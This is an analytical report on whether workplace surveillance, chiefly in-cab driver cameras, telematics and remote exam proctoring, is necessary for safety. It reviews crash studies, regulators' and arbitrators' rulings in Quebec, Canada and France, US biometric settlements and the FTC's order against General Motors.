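Monitoring can detect what it was designed to detect without making anyone safer. Since December 2017, US rules have required nearly all heavy lorries to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

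Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, compared small carriers with large ones, many of which already had the devices, before and after the rule took effect. Drivers kept to the limits on hours much more often afterwards, but accidents at small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. At carriers with a single lorry, violations of the hours rules fell by 43 per cent, while violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent, according to a University of Arkansas summary of the later journal article. Drivers who could no longer exceed the limits on hours probably drove faster to cover the same distance.

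The study compared small carriers with only eight large ones and followed them for less than nine months after the rule began. The predicted reduction of 1,844 crashes is also small compared with the total number of lorry crashes in the United States, so the researchers could have missed a real benefit of that size. But the rule plausibly caused the rise in unsafe driving, and an official estimate based on fatigue alone would leave out that harm.

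Trials of cameras with coaching have had better results, although they measure risky driving, not crashes. *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi) reports a Virginia Tech trial of a DriveCam camera system at two carriers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates the industry, paid for the work. The cameras recorded without giving feedback for four weeks. For the next thirteen weeks, a light flashed when the camera saved a clip, and managers reviewed the worst clips with the drivers. Recorded events per mile fell by 37 per cent at one carrier and 52 per cent at the other.

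The trial had no control group, and the researchers call the effects small. The reported significance levels correspond to one-sided tests; under the more usual two-sided test, both results would have fallen just short of the conventional threshold. The carriers had seven collisions in total during the trial, far too few to show whether the system prevented any.

A later Virginia Tech study followed 354 drivers in seven fleets. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), which doesn't name the study's funder, gives results for two of the fleets, where serious events fell by 64 and 37 per cent during nine months of monitoring and coaching. About 95 per cent of all recorded events were minor.

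Fewer recorded events may not mean fewer crashes. On an archived page about in-vehicle monitoring, NIOSH asks whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash. Bell and colleagues also write that drivers learn to "drive softer" to avoid triggering the camera, and may keep using their phones. The vendor in their trial would normally correct for this by adjusting the trigger from time to time so that clips kept arriving at a steady rate, but NIOSH insisted on a fixed trigger for its measurements.

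The vendor's practice has a sensible purpose, but because of it the number of clips cannot be evidence that a danger has decreased. An employer could keep receiving footage at the same rate however carefully its drivers drove. Anyone assessing a vendor's statistics should ask whether the trigger changed during the period they cover.

### Whether the employer needs the data

Even if a camera prevents accidents, the employer may not need to see what it records, because the device could warn the driver without sending anything to the company. So the employer most needs evidence comparing warnings to the driver alone with warnings to both the driver and the company.

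A 2017 study made that comparison at an Australian freight company. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises it for customers. Seeing Machines, which makes the camera, paid Monash University for the research, extracted the data and employed one of the researchers as a senior scientist.

The camera tracked drivers' eyelids in three successive periods. In all three, the vendor's staff watched a three-second clip of each event to check that the driver looked drowsy. In the first period, neither the driver nor the company received an alert. In the second, the cab sounded an alarm and the seat vibrated. In the third, the vendor also notified the company's dispatch centre of each confirmed event, and the dispatchers could speak to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. Drowsiness events fell from 56 per 1,000 hours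 of driving in the first period to about 18 in the second and 1.3 in the third. After adjustment for hours driven, the reductions from the first period were 66 and 94 per cent.

The first figure shows that drowsiness events fell by about two thirds while the employer received no alerts. The camera still sent clips to the vendor in that period, but the alarm sounded before anyone had checked them, so a closed-loop device could presumably have done the same. The second figure is strong evidence for the employer, because also alerting the company removed more than four fifths of the remaining events.

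But the employer should not rely too heavily on those figures. The study had no control group, and only 16 of its 342 lorries were in use with the camera in all three periods, although those 16 gave similar results. The company already had a strong safety programme and was adding to it. The researchers did not know which drivers were in the cabs or what the dispatchers did with the information, and they did not count crashes. Seeing Machines sells the round-the-clock service that notifies managers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that managers need to know.

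Taken at face value, the result justifies only telling the dispatcher that the driver of a particular lorry is drowsy at that moment. The study gives no reason to think the company also had to keep the clip, and it did not test whether disciplining drivers helped. An employer could probably get most of the benefit from a live message with no picture, deleted at the end of the shift. The human check screens out false alarms before they reach the employer, but only by showing a stranger close-up footage of the driver's face.

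For other kinds of dangerous driving, a warning alone may do much less. Bell and colleagues divided 20 sites into three groups. Two groups received warning lights in one period and the lights plus weekly coaching from supervisors in another, while the third served as a control. They mainly measured whether a randomly sampled clip showed seriously risky driving.

With lights alone, the odds of seriously risky driving fell an estimated 14 per cent further than in the control group. This difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a reduction of about half to an increase of 43 per cent. With both lights and coaching, the odds fell 48 per cent further than in the control group, so the supervisor's access to the footage seems to have mattered a good deal in this trial. One weakness is that the camera vendor supplied the equipment and scored the clips, though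 it used the same scoring method throughout.

The two studies plausibly differ because a loud noise wakes a driver who may not know they are falling asleep, while a red light adds little for a driver who already knows they have braked hard. *Information, assessment, or decision* (Picco, Stuiver and colleagues, 2025) also found that real-time feedback on speed and following distance had only a limited effect on people in a driving simulator, though feedback that told them what to do worked better.

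An employer who wants to coach drivers can therefore make a reasonable case for seeing some data, but it still has to justify which data it sees and how long it keeps them. The Virginia Tech study reported by Heavy Duty Trucking found that coaching worked better within a week of the event. This supports reviewing clips quickly and weakens the case for storing them for months for later coaching.

Footage may be unnecessary for managing some risks. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) describes oil-field workers whose pickups carried plug-in devices that measured driving. After the company revealed the devices and coached the drivers, speeding fell by 60 per cent and aggressive driving by 50 per cent. An employer worried mainly about speed would have to explain why it also needed a camera pointed at the driver. The trial did not follow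 good practice in one respect, because the vendor first installed the devices without the drivers' knowledge.

Monitoring may not need to be permanent, either. Heavy Duty Trucking gives results for two fleets, and in both, serious events were still well below their starting level two months after the researchers withdrew the system. Bell and colleagues also found a lasting improvement after the coaching ended, although their cameras kept recording and the drivers presumably knew it. A few months of monitoring followed by a break might therefore achieve much of what an employer wants. Two months is a short follow-up, so the employer could repeat the monitoring if accidents began to rise.

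Some alternatives involve no monitoring. The interviews in *I'm Not Right to Drive* describe company practices that reduce the risk from fatigue, and personal and financial pressures that lead people to drive when they know they should not. A haulier whose rosters leave drivers too little time to sleep should change the rosters before it argues that a camera is necessary. The two measures can also work together, but a regulator is entitled to ask what the haulier tried first.

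### Monitoring that makes work more dangerous

The necessity test normally compares the safety benefits of monitoring with the loss of privacy, but monitoring can also make people less safe. HRD reports that the US Government Accountability Office found surveillance can both reduce and cause injuries. That summary is broadly accurate, but the underlying evidence is weaker than it sounds.

GAO interviewed 11 organisations and reviewed 122 studies for *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025. Thirteen studies found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury, and four found that it can increase it. Seven of the organisations said that employers who use monitoring to measure productivity may push people to work faster, which can lead to injuries. One researcher gave the example of delivery drivers who take risks to meet time limits that ignore traffic.

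The thirteen positive studies include a paper on antenna design for radio tags, a pilot study of ballet dancers and several attempts to predict construction workers' fatigue from sensors. Papers like these are better evidence that a device can detect something than that using it reduces injuries. The negative evidence is no stronger. Two papers, a literature review on workplace monitoring and a study of fatigue sensors in construction, appear on both the positive and negative lists. GAO warns that many of the studies relied on self-reports and that few followed workers over time.

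An earlier report, GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), summarised public comments invited by the White House. Forty-nine commenters said that surveillance tools can make work less safe, and 15 said they can make it safer. These figures count only people who chose to comment. *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that GAO's report "buries these benefits under alarmist framing". ITIF has a point about emphasis, since four commenters, including a union, had said that the tools help to prevent illness. But its criticism does not address other commenters' claim that faster work causes injuries.

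An employer claiming a safety exemption should have to show whether the same system sets, or feeds into, speed targets. If it does, the employer should also have to provide injury figures from before and after it introduced the system, because the benefit it claims may be smaller than the harm. Industry trade association representatives told GAO that most surveillance tools were designed for safety and security and may measure productivity poorly, which is a reason for caution about using safety data to set targets.

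### Amazon's scanners in France

In the dispute over Amazon's French warehouses, a regulator and a court applied the necessity test to the same facts and disagreed. Workers there carry handheld scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. According to the law firm BCLP (2024), the French data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated after press reports and employee complaints. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. Amazon defended its systems as necessary for safety and quality as well as efficiency, and later appealed.

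The CNIL objected to three indicators that Amazon calculated from the scans:

- The "stow machine gun" flagged a worker who scanned two items for storage less than 1.25 seconds apart.
- "Idle time" recorded that a scanner had been inactive for more than ten minutes.
- "Latency time" covered scanner activity just before and after breaks.

The CNIL called the system "excessively intrusive" (Insurance Journal, 2024). It also thought it was excessive to keep all the data and resulting statistics on every worker, including temporary staff, for 31 days.

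According to PPC Land, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three indicators were lawful. It accepted that the "stow machine gun" served to find handling and storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and noted that it applied to only one of four kinds of task. The court found the idle time indicator proportionate because it ignored shorter pauses and did not govern the breaks workers are entitled to by law.

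But the court agreed with the CNIL about storage. Amazon had said it used the indicators to reassign staff, give advice and support, plan work and evaluate performance. The GDPR put the burden of proof on Amazon, and it had not shown that any of these purposes required keeping every indicator for 31 days. The judges called the breach serious negligence. They reduced the fine to €15 million, which also covered failures that Amazon had not contested, including poor information for temporary workers and weak security for its video surveillance.

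The case was not about a safety exemption, but a safety argument would fit some of the indicators better than others. Scanning too quickly may mean that a worker is placing items carelessly, and a badly stacked item can fall on somebody. An alert might get workers to slow down. It is much harder to name an injury that the idle time indicator prevents, so if Amazon had needed to rely on safety alone, that indicator would probably have failed at the first question.

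The court examined each indicator separately, then considered how long Amazon kept the data. Amazon won where it could point to a narrow trigger and a specific purpose, but lost where it had applied one long retention period to everything. If a court took the same approach to a haulier, it might accept a live drowsiness alert to the dispatcher but reject storing the clips behind it for a month.

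## Cameras and telematics in vehicles

A driver monitoring system is an in-cab camera or sensor with software that detects signs of fatigue or distraction. Fleets often buy it together with telematics, devices that record and transmit a vehicle's location, movement and driver behaviour. The same online dashboard may show a manager drowsiness alarms, a live map of the vehicles and a list of long stops, so an employer that buys the product to prevent crashes usually gets other functions too.

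### What the system does, step by step

The camera usually sits on the windscreen or dashboard, facing the driver, and many models have a second lens facing the road. Software on the device finds the driver's face in each frame and estimates the position of the eyelids and head and the direction of the gaze. A common measure of drowsiness is the share of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids cover most of the pupils. For distraction, the software may time how long the driver looks away from the road, or check for a phone in the driver's hand. Motion sensors detect hard braking, sharp turns and impacts.

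When one of these measurements crosses a threshold, the device sounds an alarm, saves a clip, or both. The clip usually has to include the seconds before the event, so the camera films continuously and overwrites unneeded footage. The system's design and settings determine whether it keeps only the clip or the whole journey, and several of the disputes below are about this.

The device then sends the clip to the vendor, whose staff watch it to discard false alarms and label the rest. Confirmed events appear on the employer's dashboard, which may also combine them into a score for each driver. A manager decides whether to ignore each event, coach the driver or start disciplinary proceedings.

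A device that only warned the driver could stop after the alarm, and the EU requires the drowsiness warnings built into new vehicles to work in roughly this way. Each later step gives somebody else information about the driver. A safety function can become a management function at any stage:

| Stage | Safety function | How it becomes a management function |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Watches the driver while the vehicle is moving | Filming continues during breaks |
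| Detection | Looks for signs of a danger, such as closing eyes | The list of events grows to include idling or rudeness |
| Trigger | Reacts when a risk is serious enough | The vendor adjusts the threshold to keep clips coming |
| Upload | Sends a few seconds around an event | Managers can open the whole journey or watch live |
| Human review | Removes false alarms | Reviewers also report unrelated conduct |
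| Score | Shows who needs training | The employer uses it for bonuses, shifts or rankings |
| Follow-up | A supervisor coaches the driver promptly | The clip goes into a disciplinary file |

Driver scores are especially easy to misuse because they don't show what went into them. According to Rostain, a Harvard law student who writes for the blog OnLabor, Amazon's delivery drivers get weekly scores that count sudden braking, reversing beyond a certain distance, the jostling of a phone and sipping water. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell whether a poor score reflects reckless driving or drinking water.

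### The Coach Canada ruling

In the Quebec dispute over Coach Canada's buses, an arbitrator had to judge most of these stages separately. The company fitted Samsara cameras to its whole fleet in 2023, replacing an older system. Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring* describes how they worked. (Despite the headline, this was a labour arbitration.) One camera filmed the road, and the other filmed the driver from head to knees, with sound, from when the engine started until 15 minutes after it stopped. Software looked for tailgating, running red lights, phone use and unfastened seat belts, and cut out clips of 2 to 10 seconds. Samsara's staff checked these before forwarding confirmed incidents to management.

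The company could see much more than these clips. According to *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles*, a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, the supplier stored the footage for 90 days, and the company could open any of it whether or not the software had flagged an incident. Managers could watch the live feed for up to ten minutes per bus per month. The bus-tracking page also showed a photo of each driver, which the cab camera updated every two minutes. The company also used clips of incidents for training, sometimes without the driver's consent.

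The drivers' union filed a grievance under Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which protects dignity, private life and fair and reasonable working conditions. The union objected to continuous filming by a camera aimed at the driver, even when the bus was not in service, as well as to live monitoring, the use of drivers' images without consent, and the storage of recordings for purposes other than those that justified collecting them.

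The arbitrator, Francine Lamy, upheld part of the grievance on 28 August 2025, but she accepted the core of the system. She found that using AI to detect dangerous driving was justified and necessary because the company had a legal duty to carry passengers safely, Quebec's transport authorities supervised it strictly, and its drivers operated heavy vehicles.

She then considered what the other features added, and ruled against four of them:

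- Live viewing was unnecessary, because the software already flagged safety concerns.
- Unrestricted access to stored footage let managers watch drivers for any purpose, without reasonable cause.
- The photos on the vehicle map gave managers a further way to watch drivers that safety did not require.
- The company had circulated videos of incidents for training with the faces blurred, but people who knew the drivers could still recognise them.

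In her view, the company had not shown that any of these was rationally linked to preventing accidents, proportionate to that aim, or justified on another legitimate ground. She noted that courts had compared continuous surveillance to "a foreman who constantly watches them throughout their shift", including during breaks and meals.

Lamy gave the company 90 days to disable these features. Lamy also ordered it to restrict footage of incidents to staff who needed it, and to stop sharing training videos unless it completely hid the driver's identity or had explicit consent. Each affected driver received $100. Because of insolvency proceedings, the company owed nothing for the period before its sale in December 2024. A large employer could easily afford $100 per driver, so the order to disable the features matters more.

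The two summaries leave it unclear whether the cameras may still record continuously. Canadian HR Reporter writes that continuous recording was unlawful, but the order it describes only ends unrestricted access to the recordings. Fasken lists storing footage unrelated to incidents among the excessive practices. A cautious employer would therefore restrict access to footage of uneventful driving and also delete it. Neither summary mentions the undisclosed biometric tracking that Baysal described, so its effect on the decision is unclear.

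### How much of a journey to keep

Quebec's privacy regulator had answered the storage question more directly three months earlier. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025) investigated Crane Supply, a pipe and valve wholesaler whose cameras filmed drivers from when the engine started until 20 minutes after it stopped. The company kept all the footage for 14 days. Branch managers received a daily list of incidents, without images, and company policy allowed only three senior managers to open the recordings. Crane argued that in practice this was close to a system that recorded only incidents.

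In Quebec, an employer must show that its purpose is legitimate, real and important, and that the intrusion is proportionate. It cannot avoid this test by getting drivers' consent. The Commission wrote that employers must not use safety as a generic purpose and must tie it to concrete situations or specific risks. Arbitrators had earlier accepted cameras in refuse lorries, concrete mixers and lorries carrying liquid hydrogen, but had rejected them in food delivery lorries where the employer had no evidence of danger.

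Crane's evidence was uneven. A vice-president first told the investigators that the company's vehicles carried nothing dangerous or flammable. Crane later said that they occasionally did, but it documented only adhesives in containers of up to four litres, and the Commission was not persuaded that these made the vehicles dangerous. Of the 62 incidents Crane listed, five involved its pick-up trucks, and a Crane pick-up caused only one of those, by reversing into another Crane truck at a loading dock. The Commission nevertheless accepted that both the heavy lorries and the pick-ups posed a real risk, and found that the benefits of the system outweighed the harm to drivers.

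Crane still lost, because it had not done enough to limit the intrusion. The cameras in the earlier cases had saved only a few seconds before and after a jolt. When investigators asked about this option, a vice-president first said he did not think such a system was available, then said that drivers do not always brake before an accident. The company later wrote that a proper investigation needs the whole sequence of events. That is reasonable, since the cause of a crash may occur several minutes earlier, but the company gave no example in which a short clip would have been inadequate.

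The Commission ordered Crane either to limit its cab footage to a set number of seconds around a defined incident or to stop filming inside the cab. Crane also had to stop recording once the engine was off and destroy the excess footage. Crane had said that the extra 20 minutes helped it detect problems with unloading, but the Commission doubted that a camera pointing into the cab would show them. A lawyer quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Rules around workplace surveillance clarified in Quebec ruling* thought the decision would reassure employers whose staff drive large, dangerous vehicles, but warned them not to read it as a "blanket authorization".

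A system that saves only short clips can still be too intrusive, as Trimac, a large North American haulier of bulk goods, found in 2022. Its cameras faced the road, but a microphone recorded sound in the cab whenever the truck was on. When certain events occurred, such as the truck drifting out of its lane, the device saved the eight seconds before and the four seconds after. Trimac argued that these clips amounted to only 1 per cent of driving time.

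The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Trimac's use of an audio and video surveillance device* (2022) accepted that Trimac had a legitimate need for the system and that it could work. But drivers rest and sleep in their cabs with the engine idling, and talk to relatives and doctors there. The office understood that the system would save off-duty audio only if there was a collision while the truck was parked. The office saw no use even for that recording, because other sensors could detect the collision and the audio could not help coach someone who was not driving.

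Trimac replied that until recently it had been unable to limit the microphone to working hours, because it came on with the ignition. By March 2022 a software update had solved the problem. The microphone now switches off when the driver applies the parking brake, after 15 minutes of idling, or five minutes after the engine stops. A regulator who hears that a product can't work any other way should therefore ask whether anyone has checked with the vendor recently.

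About 150 employees could log in to the portal that held Trimac's clips. A tab labelled "View All" showed them every clip from their branch or region for 90 days. Trimac told them not to open it, but the commissioner's office called this instruction an inadequate safeguard. Trimac removed the tab and limited full access to two safety executives.

Trimac had also failed to tell drivers that it might use the recordings to discipline them. Canadian federal law lets some employers collect data without consent if they need it to manage the employment relationship and have told employees about that purpose. In its early messages, Trimac mainly told drivers that the system was there to protect them. Its lawyers warned it about the omission, but it didn't issue clear guidance until six months later, about two years after installing the system. After that, the commissioner's office accepted that Trimac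 could rely on the exception to consent, so the company may still use clips in disciplinary cases.

In *Transportation company's constant surveillance of drivers is more intrusive than necessary*, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2021) examined Oculus Transport, which recorded all sound in the cab while the engine ran and overwrote it after 72 hours. Oculus wanted to prove that its drivers used two-way radios correctly on remote forest roads. The office accepted this purpose but asked why the company could not record the radio channel alone. The driver who complained had removed the device, and Oculus dismissed him after he refused to agree to audio surveillance. The company later stopped recording sound.

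HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy* describes a 2024 arbitration about tree fallers who spent two to three paid hours a day travelling in company vehicles. Cameras continuously recorded video and sound inside the vehicles, and the arbitrator found numerous privacy and procedural breaches. A camera that films the whole cabin also records passengers, and the risk of dangerous driving is no reason to monitor them.

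### Who could see the footage in Rochester

Public records about AI cameras on city buses in Rochester, Minnesota, show how hard it can be to establish who sees the footage. Transdev, a private company, runs the buses for the city and contracts with Lytx, which supplies the cameras. For *FOIA Documents Show "Intrusive" AI System is Monitoring Rochester Bus Drivers*, Workday Magazine obtained emails and planning documents through a public records request. It could not get the contract between Transdev and Lytx that way because both companies are private.

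The city's transit and parking director wrote in an email that earlier cameras had reacted to aggressive acceleration, hard braking and hard cornering. The new ones use AI to detect running a red light or stop sign, and distractions such as eating, holding an object or looking out of the window for too long. The director called the system incredibly useful, but added that "it does feel intrusive".

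A 2024 safety plan with Transdev's branding listed daily checks of Lytx video clips, and coaching by a safety manager and road supervisors. Transdev told a magazine that only authorised people could see the video, for legitimate purposes "such as safety, training, and incident review", wording that also allows other purposes.

City staff apparently did not have direct access to Transdev's footage. In a May 2025 email, a city employee whose own camera had failed asked a colleague whether there was a way to get it. According to a union steward, managers may study a recording for weeks before a driver or union representative first sees it in a meeting. The magazine could not establish how the city, Transdev and Lytx exchange the information, and none of them answered its questions about this.

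Workers also say the software misjudges drivers. Rochester's drivers learn to continue through a yellow light when braking hard might throw elderly passengers to the floor, but the system can flag this as a violation. Workers also say the system flagged a driver for passing a red light while police were directing traffic through roadworks. The union has an interest in these stories, and the article gives no error rates, but they are plausible because a camera that detects a red light may not detect the officer overriding it.

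The drivers' latest contract includes a six-month trial in which an AI flag leads to progressive discipline. Before, a flag could lead to immediate suspension. Workers say they have already seen less overreach and fewer mistaken flags.

School bus drivers in Toronto won a more detailed agreement in May 2026, when their employer was replacing its cameras with Samsara's. Their union, Unifor (2026), reports that alerts and scores cannot be the sole basis for discipline, and that someone must first review the footage and investigate. The agreement also bans storing biometric data that would allow facial recognition, restricts access and live viewing, and limits how long the company keeps footage. An employer could still treat a score as one reason among several, so the drivers' right to contest a decision remains important.

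### Biometric suits in Illinois

Drivers in Illinois have sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Their main difficulty is showing that a camera that detects behavior such as phone use also collects face geometry.

Joshua Lewis, a lorry driver, sued his employer, Maverick Transportation, and Lytx in November 2021. According to FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*, he alleged that Lytx's system scanned drivers' faces and used the results to identify what they were doing. Lytx replied that its software detects driving behaviours, not drivers' identities, and collects no biometric data. The court refused to dismiss the case. One of the drivers' law firms says the ruling confirmed that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies whether or not a company uses the data to identify anyone.

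The case settled before trial. In *Final Approval Order*, Rosenstengel (2025) approved a $4.25 million fund on 25 July 2025 for people who drove in Illinois between October 2016 and January 2025 with a Lytx event recorder whose AI predicted distracted driving. The judge specified that the settlement was not an admission of liability. Only 3,599 of an estimated 85,000 drivers responded, so FreightWaves expected payments of about $631 for Illinois residents and $845 for others. If everyone had claimed, the fund would have paid about $50 each before legal fees.

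J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company, also agreed to pay $976,276 to settle a class action over Lytx's inward-facing cameras, according to the ClassAction.org notice *$976K+ J.B. Hunt Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*. The settlement covers about 4,102 current and former employees and received preliminary approval in August 2025.

Drivers alleged that Samsara collected their biometric data when a customer enabled a feature called Camera ID, according to the *Karling v. Samsara Inc. Settlement Agreement*. *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit* reported that the settlement still needed final court approval. Mealey's (2025), in *Truck Drivers' BIPA Claims Over In-Cab Cameras Partly Remanded*, reported that a federal judge had returned part of two truckers' separate case to state court and kept the rest.

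The Lytx and Samsara cases settled without a final ruling on whether driver cameras violate the Act. The 2024 limit on damages has made new suits less valuable, but employers still have reason to be careful. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, writes that an employer's duties depend on what a tool collects and how the employer uses the results, whatever the tool is called. The firm counts four states with biometric privacy laws: Colorado, Illinois, Texas and Washington.

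Complying with the Illinois Act would not necessarily reduce monitoring. The main complaints against Lytx were that it had no public schedule for destroying biometric data and had told drivers too little. A company can fix both problems while it continues filming, by publishing a policy and having drivers sign a form.

### General Motors and the insurers

Vehicle makers can also reuse driving data. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint against General Motors that concerned private motorists. GM's OnStar service offers drivers emergency help and navigation, and GM promoted its Smart Driver feature as a way for them to assess and improve their driving.

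The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading process to enrol customers. GM then collected their precise location, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. A customer who accepted a tool for safer driving could therefore pay more for insurance. GM ended the programme in 2024, after the *New York Times* reported on it.

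The FTC finalised its order against GM in January 2026 without imposing a fine. For five years, GM may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20 years, it must generally get customers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their vehicles, and must let them obtain and delete those data.

One exception lets GM share a vehicle's location with emergency responders without that consent. It is a good model for a safety exemption because it specifies what data can be shared, with whom and when. GM could not use it to justify selling hard-braking records to an insurer.

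The FTC's case against GM has limits as a precedent for employers. The FTC's main complaint was that GM had misled people and shared their data without consent, so a company that explained the same sale clearly and got consent might have been in a much stronger position. Employed drivers also have less freedom than car buyers to refuse such terms, because refusing may mean finding another job.

### The case for the cameras

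The strongest argument for cameras is that they can prevent crashes, and most people who die in crashes involving large lorries are outside the lorry. The Commission in Quebec similarly found that safety measures at Crane benefited the whole community as well as the company. A privacy rule based only on the relationship between employer and driver leaves out the other people at risk.

Vicarious liability also makes employers responsible for harm their employees cause at work, and Rostain notes that a single lorry crash can cost a company millions of dollars. The rule is meant to make employers prevent accidents, so it would be odd to treat their interest in cameras as suspicious in itself.

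Rostain still thinks efficiency better explains why cameras are so widespread. She points out that Amazon monitors delivery drivers even though they work for contractors, an arrangement that she says lets it avoid liability for crashes. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because crash victims are trying to hold Amazon liable anyway, as she acknowledges, and a company can have other reasons to avoid crashes, such as its reputation. Her stronger evidence is that the same systems also track idling and long stops.

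Footage can also clear a driver. If a car cuts in front of a lorry and brakes, a recording may save the lorry driver's job, though the outward-facing camera will usually show this. Of the five incidents with pick-ups on Crane's list, the company used the outward camera in two and the inward camera in one. The inward camera helps when the dispute is about whether the driver checked the mirrors or was looking at the road, which is why the Commission accepted it as useful evidence.

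Some unions have negotiated bans on inward-facing cameras. The Teamsters' contract with UPS prohibits the company from using Lytx's inward-facing cameras, and a contract for Metro Transit in Minnesota's Twin Cities says that surveillance cameras may not directly monitor the driver at work. Critics can argue that such bans lead to deaths. A road-facing camera cannot record a driver's eyes closing, so a complete ban on inward-facing cameras rules out even the in-cab alarms that reduced drowsiness events in the Australian study. People in other vehicles, who are also at risk from drowsy drivers, were not represented in the negotiations.

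The safety argument is sound for alarms, although the Australian study cannot show how many deaths a ban causes. It is a much weaker defence of stored clips, scores and live viewing, which go well beyond an alarm. A union could drop its objection to alarms that send nothing to the employer and still refuse the rest.

Cameras may also create new dangers. Rostain reports that some drivers avoid checking their blind spots because the software tracks their eyes, and that others stop several times at a stop sign to avoid a penalty. She would rather companies lowered the delivery quotas that encourage speeding. That would help delivery drivers, but it wouldn't address fatigue in coach drivers who work at night.

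### Signs that a safety system has drifted

An inspector or union representative can find most of the signs in settings, access logs, policies and pay rules, without watching any footage. One sign alone may have an innocent explanation, such as a lawsuit that requires the company to keep the clip of a fatal crash for years. Several together suggest that the employer is using the system for something other than safety.

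- The camera or microphone works when the driver is off duty. Ask what switches it off, and test whether it stays off while the driver rests with the engine idling.
- The system reports events that nobody can link to an accident. Crane's list included idling for more than 15 minutes, which wastes fuel but rarely hurts anyone. Smoking is a borderline case: the Commission at first thought that detecting it fell outside Crane's stated purposes, but accepted it as a safety measure after the company argued that it distracts drivers.
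- The employer keeps footage after it has finished reviewing an incident, or keeps footage of journeys on which nothing happened.
- People who have no role in preventing accidents can open clips, or only an instruction stops them. An access log will show whether they have done so.
- Scores affect pay, bonuses, shifts or public rankings. Once a low score costs a driver money, the system is measuring performance, and drivers have a reason to avoid triggering it even when braking hard would be safer.
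- The employer's account of its purposes changes. Crane described them in three different ways during the investigation. It told the regulator that it looked at footage only after accidents or serious incidents, but its policy also allowed it to use recordings in grievances and disciplinary cases.
- New functions appear without a new assessment. Ogletree Deakins advises companies to check the vendor again whenever they enable a feature, which matters especially if the feature identifies drivers.
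- Managers treat alerts as proof. If the driver and the union cannot examine the footage before a disciplinary meeting, nobody outside management can point out the police officer who was waving the bus through.

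## Remote exams and student monitoring

Proctoring software watches a person taking an exam remotely and flags suspected cheating. Universities usually justify it as a way to protect the integrity of their exams, which is a legitimate purpose but has little to do with safety. In 2020 they also cited public health, because the COVID-19 pandemic had closed their exam halls. The risk of infection was a good reason to hold exams at home, but it did not make it necessary for software to analyse students' faces while they wrote.

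A university might reply that a nurse or engineer who cheated their way through a degree may endanger lives at work. McMaster University in Ontario allows the software in accredited courses, which include nursing and engineering. But most professional qualifications protect somebody, so this argument would extend a safety exemption to a large share of all exams.

### How the software works

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) describes in detail two programs that McMaster buys from Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from opening other files or websites during an exam and collects almost nothing about them. Respondus Monitor records them and analyses the recording.

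The student first shows photo identification to the webcam. Monitor makes a template of the student's face to check that the same person stays in front of the camera. Many systems then have the student do a room scan, turning the camera around to show that there are no notes or helpers. During the exam, Monitor tracks facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and speech. It compares the results with a baseline from other recordings and with those of other students taking the same exam, then shows the instructor which sessions to review first.

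A flag means only that the student did something the software treats as suspicious. Someone who looks away from the screen may be reading notes or just thinking. (The EU's ban on emotion recognition does not cover gaze tracking alone.)

At McMaster, the instructor receives a list of flags and talks to the student if there is a concern, but can see the recording only if the university's Academic Integrity Office authorises it. The university recorded every student in these exams, but told the commissioner that it had reviewed recordings in only two investigations since 2020, and had charged both students with misconduct. It believes that the software deters cheating, which could explain the low number, but instructors ignoring the flags could also explain it.

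### After the exam halls reopened

McMaster chose Respondus in 2020 because it could not hold exams in person. Instructors may use the software if a course is accredited or mandatory, or if the class size or type of assessment calls for it. The commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, noted that none of these criteria mentions the pandemic, so the university could keep using the software afterwards. This kind of creep is easy to miss because the software went on doing the same job after the original reason for it had gone, so a check for new functions would not reveal it.

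Ontario's public-sector privacy law allowed McMaster to collect the data only if they were necessary for a lawful activity. The province's Court of Appeal had held in 2007 that merely helpful data are not necessary, and that an institution must use another method if that would achieve its purpose. Once exam halls reopened, the university should have had serious difficulty meeting this test.

Kosseim nevertheless found the collection lawful both during and after the pandemic. The university had the power to hold exams, that power included supervising them, and no law confined supervision to a physical room. She also found that Respondus Monitor needed each item of data, because the algorithm could not flag anything without the face and gaze data, and a human needed the recordings to check the flags.

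The weakness of this reasoning is that almost any tool needs the data it was built to analyse. Whether the university needs the tool is a harder question, and Kosseim's decision largely accepts the university's answer. She was evidently uneasy about the result. McMaster had told her that it could use online proctoring for efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". She replied that the necessity requirement still applied, and recommended that all students be able to choose an in-person exam.

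The university did lose on the reuse of students' recordings. Respondus took random samples of them to improve its product and could share them with outside researchers. Students could not consent or opt out. McMaster called the data anonymised, but Kosseim held that a recording of a student is personal information even without a name attached, and that no student would expect a university to let a vendor use it for commercial purposes. Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the EU or California in this way, so it could evidently run the service without doing so.

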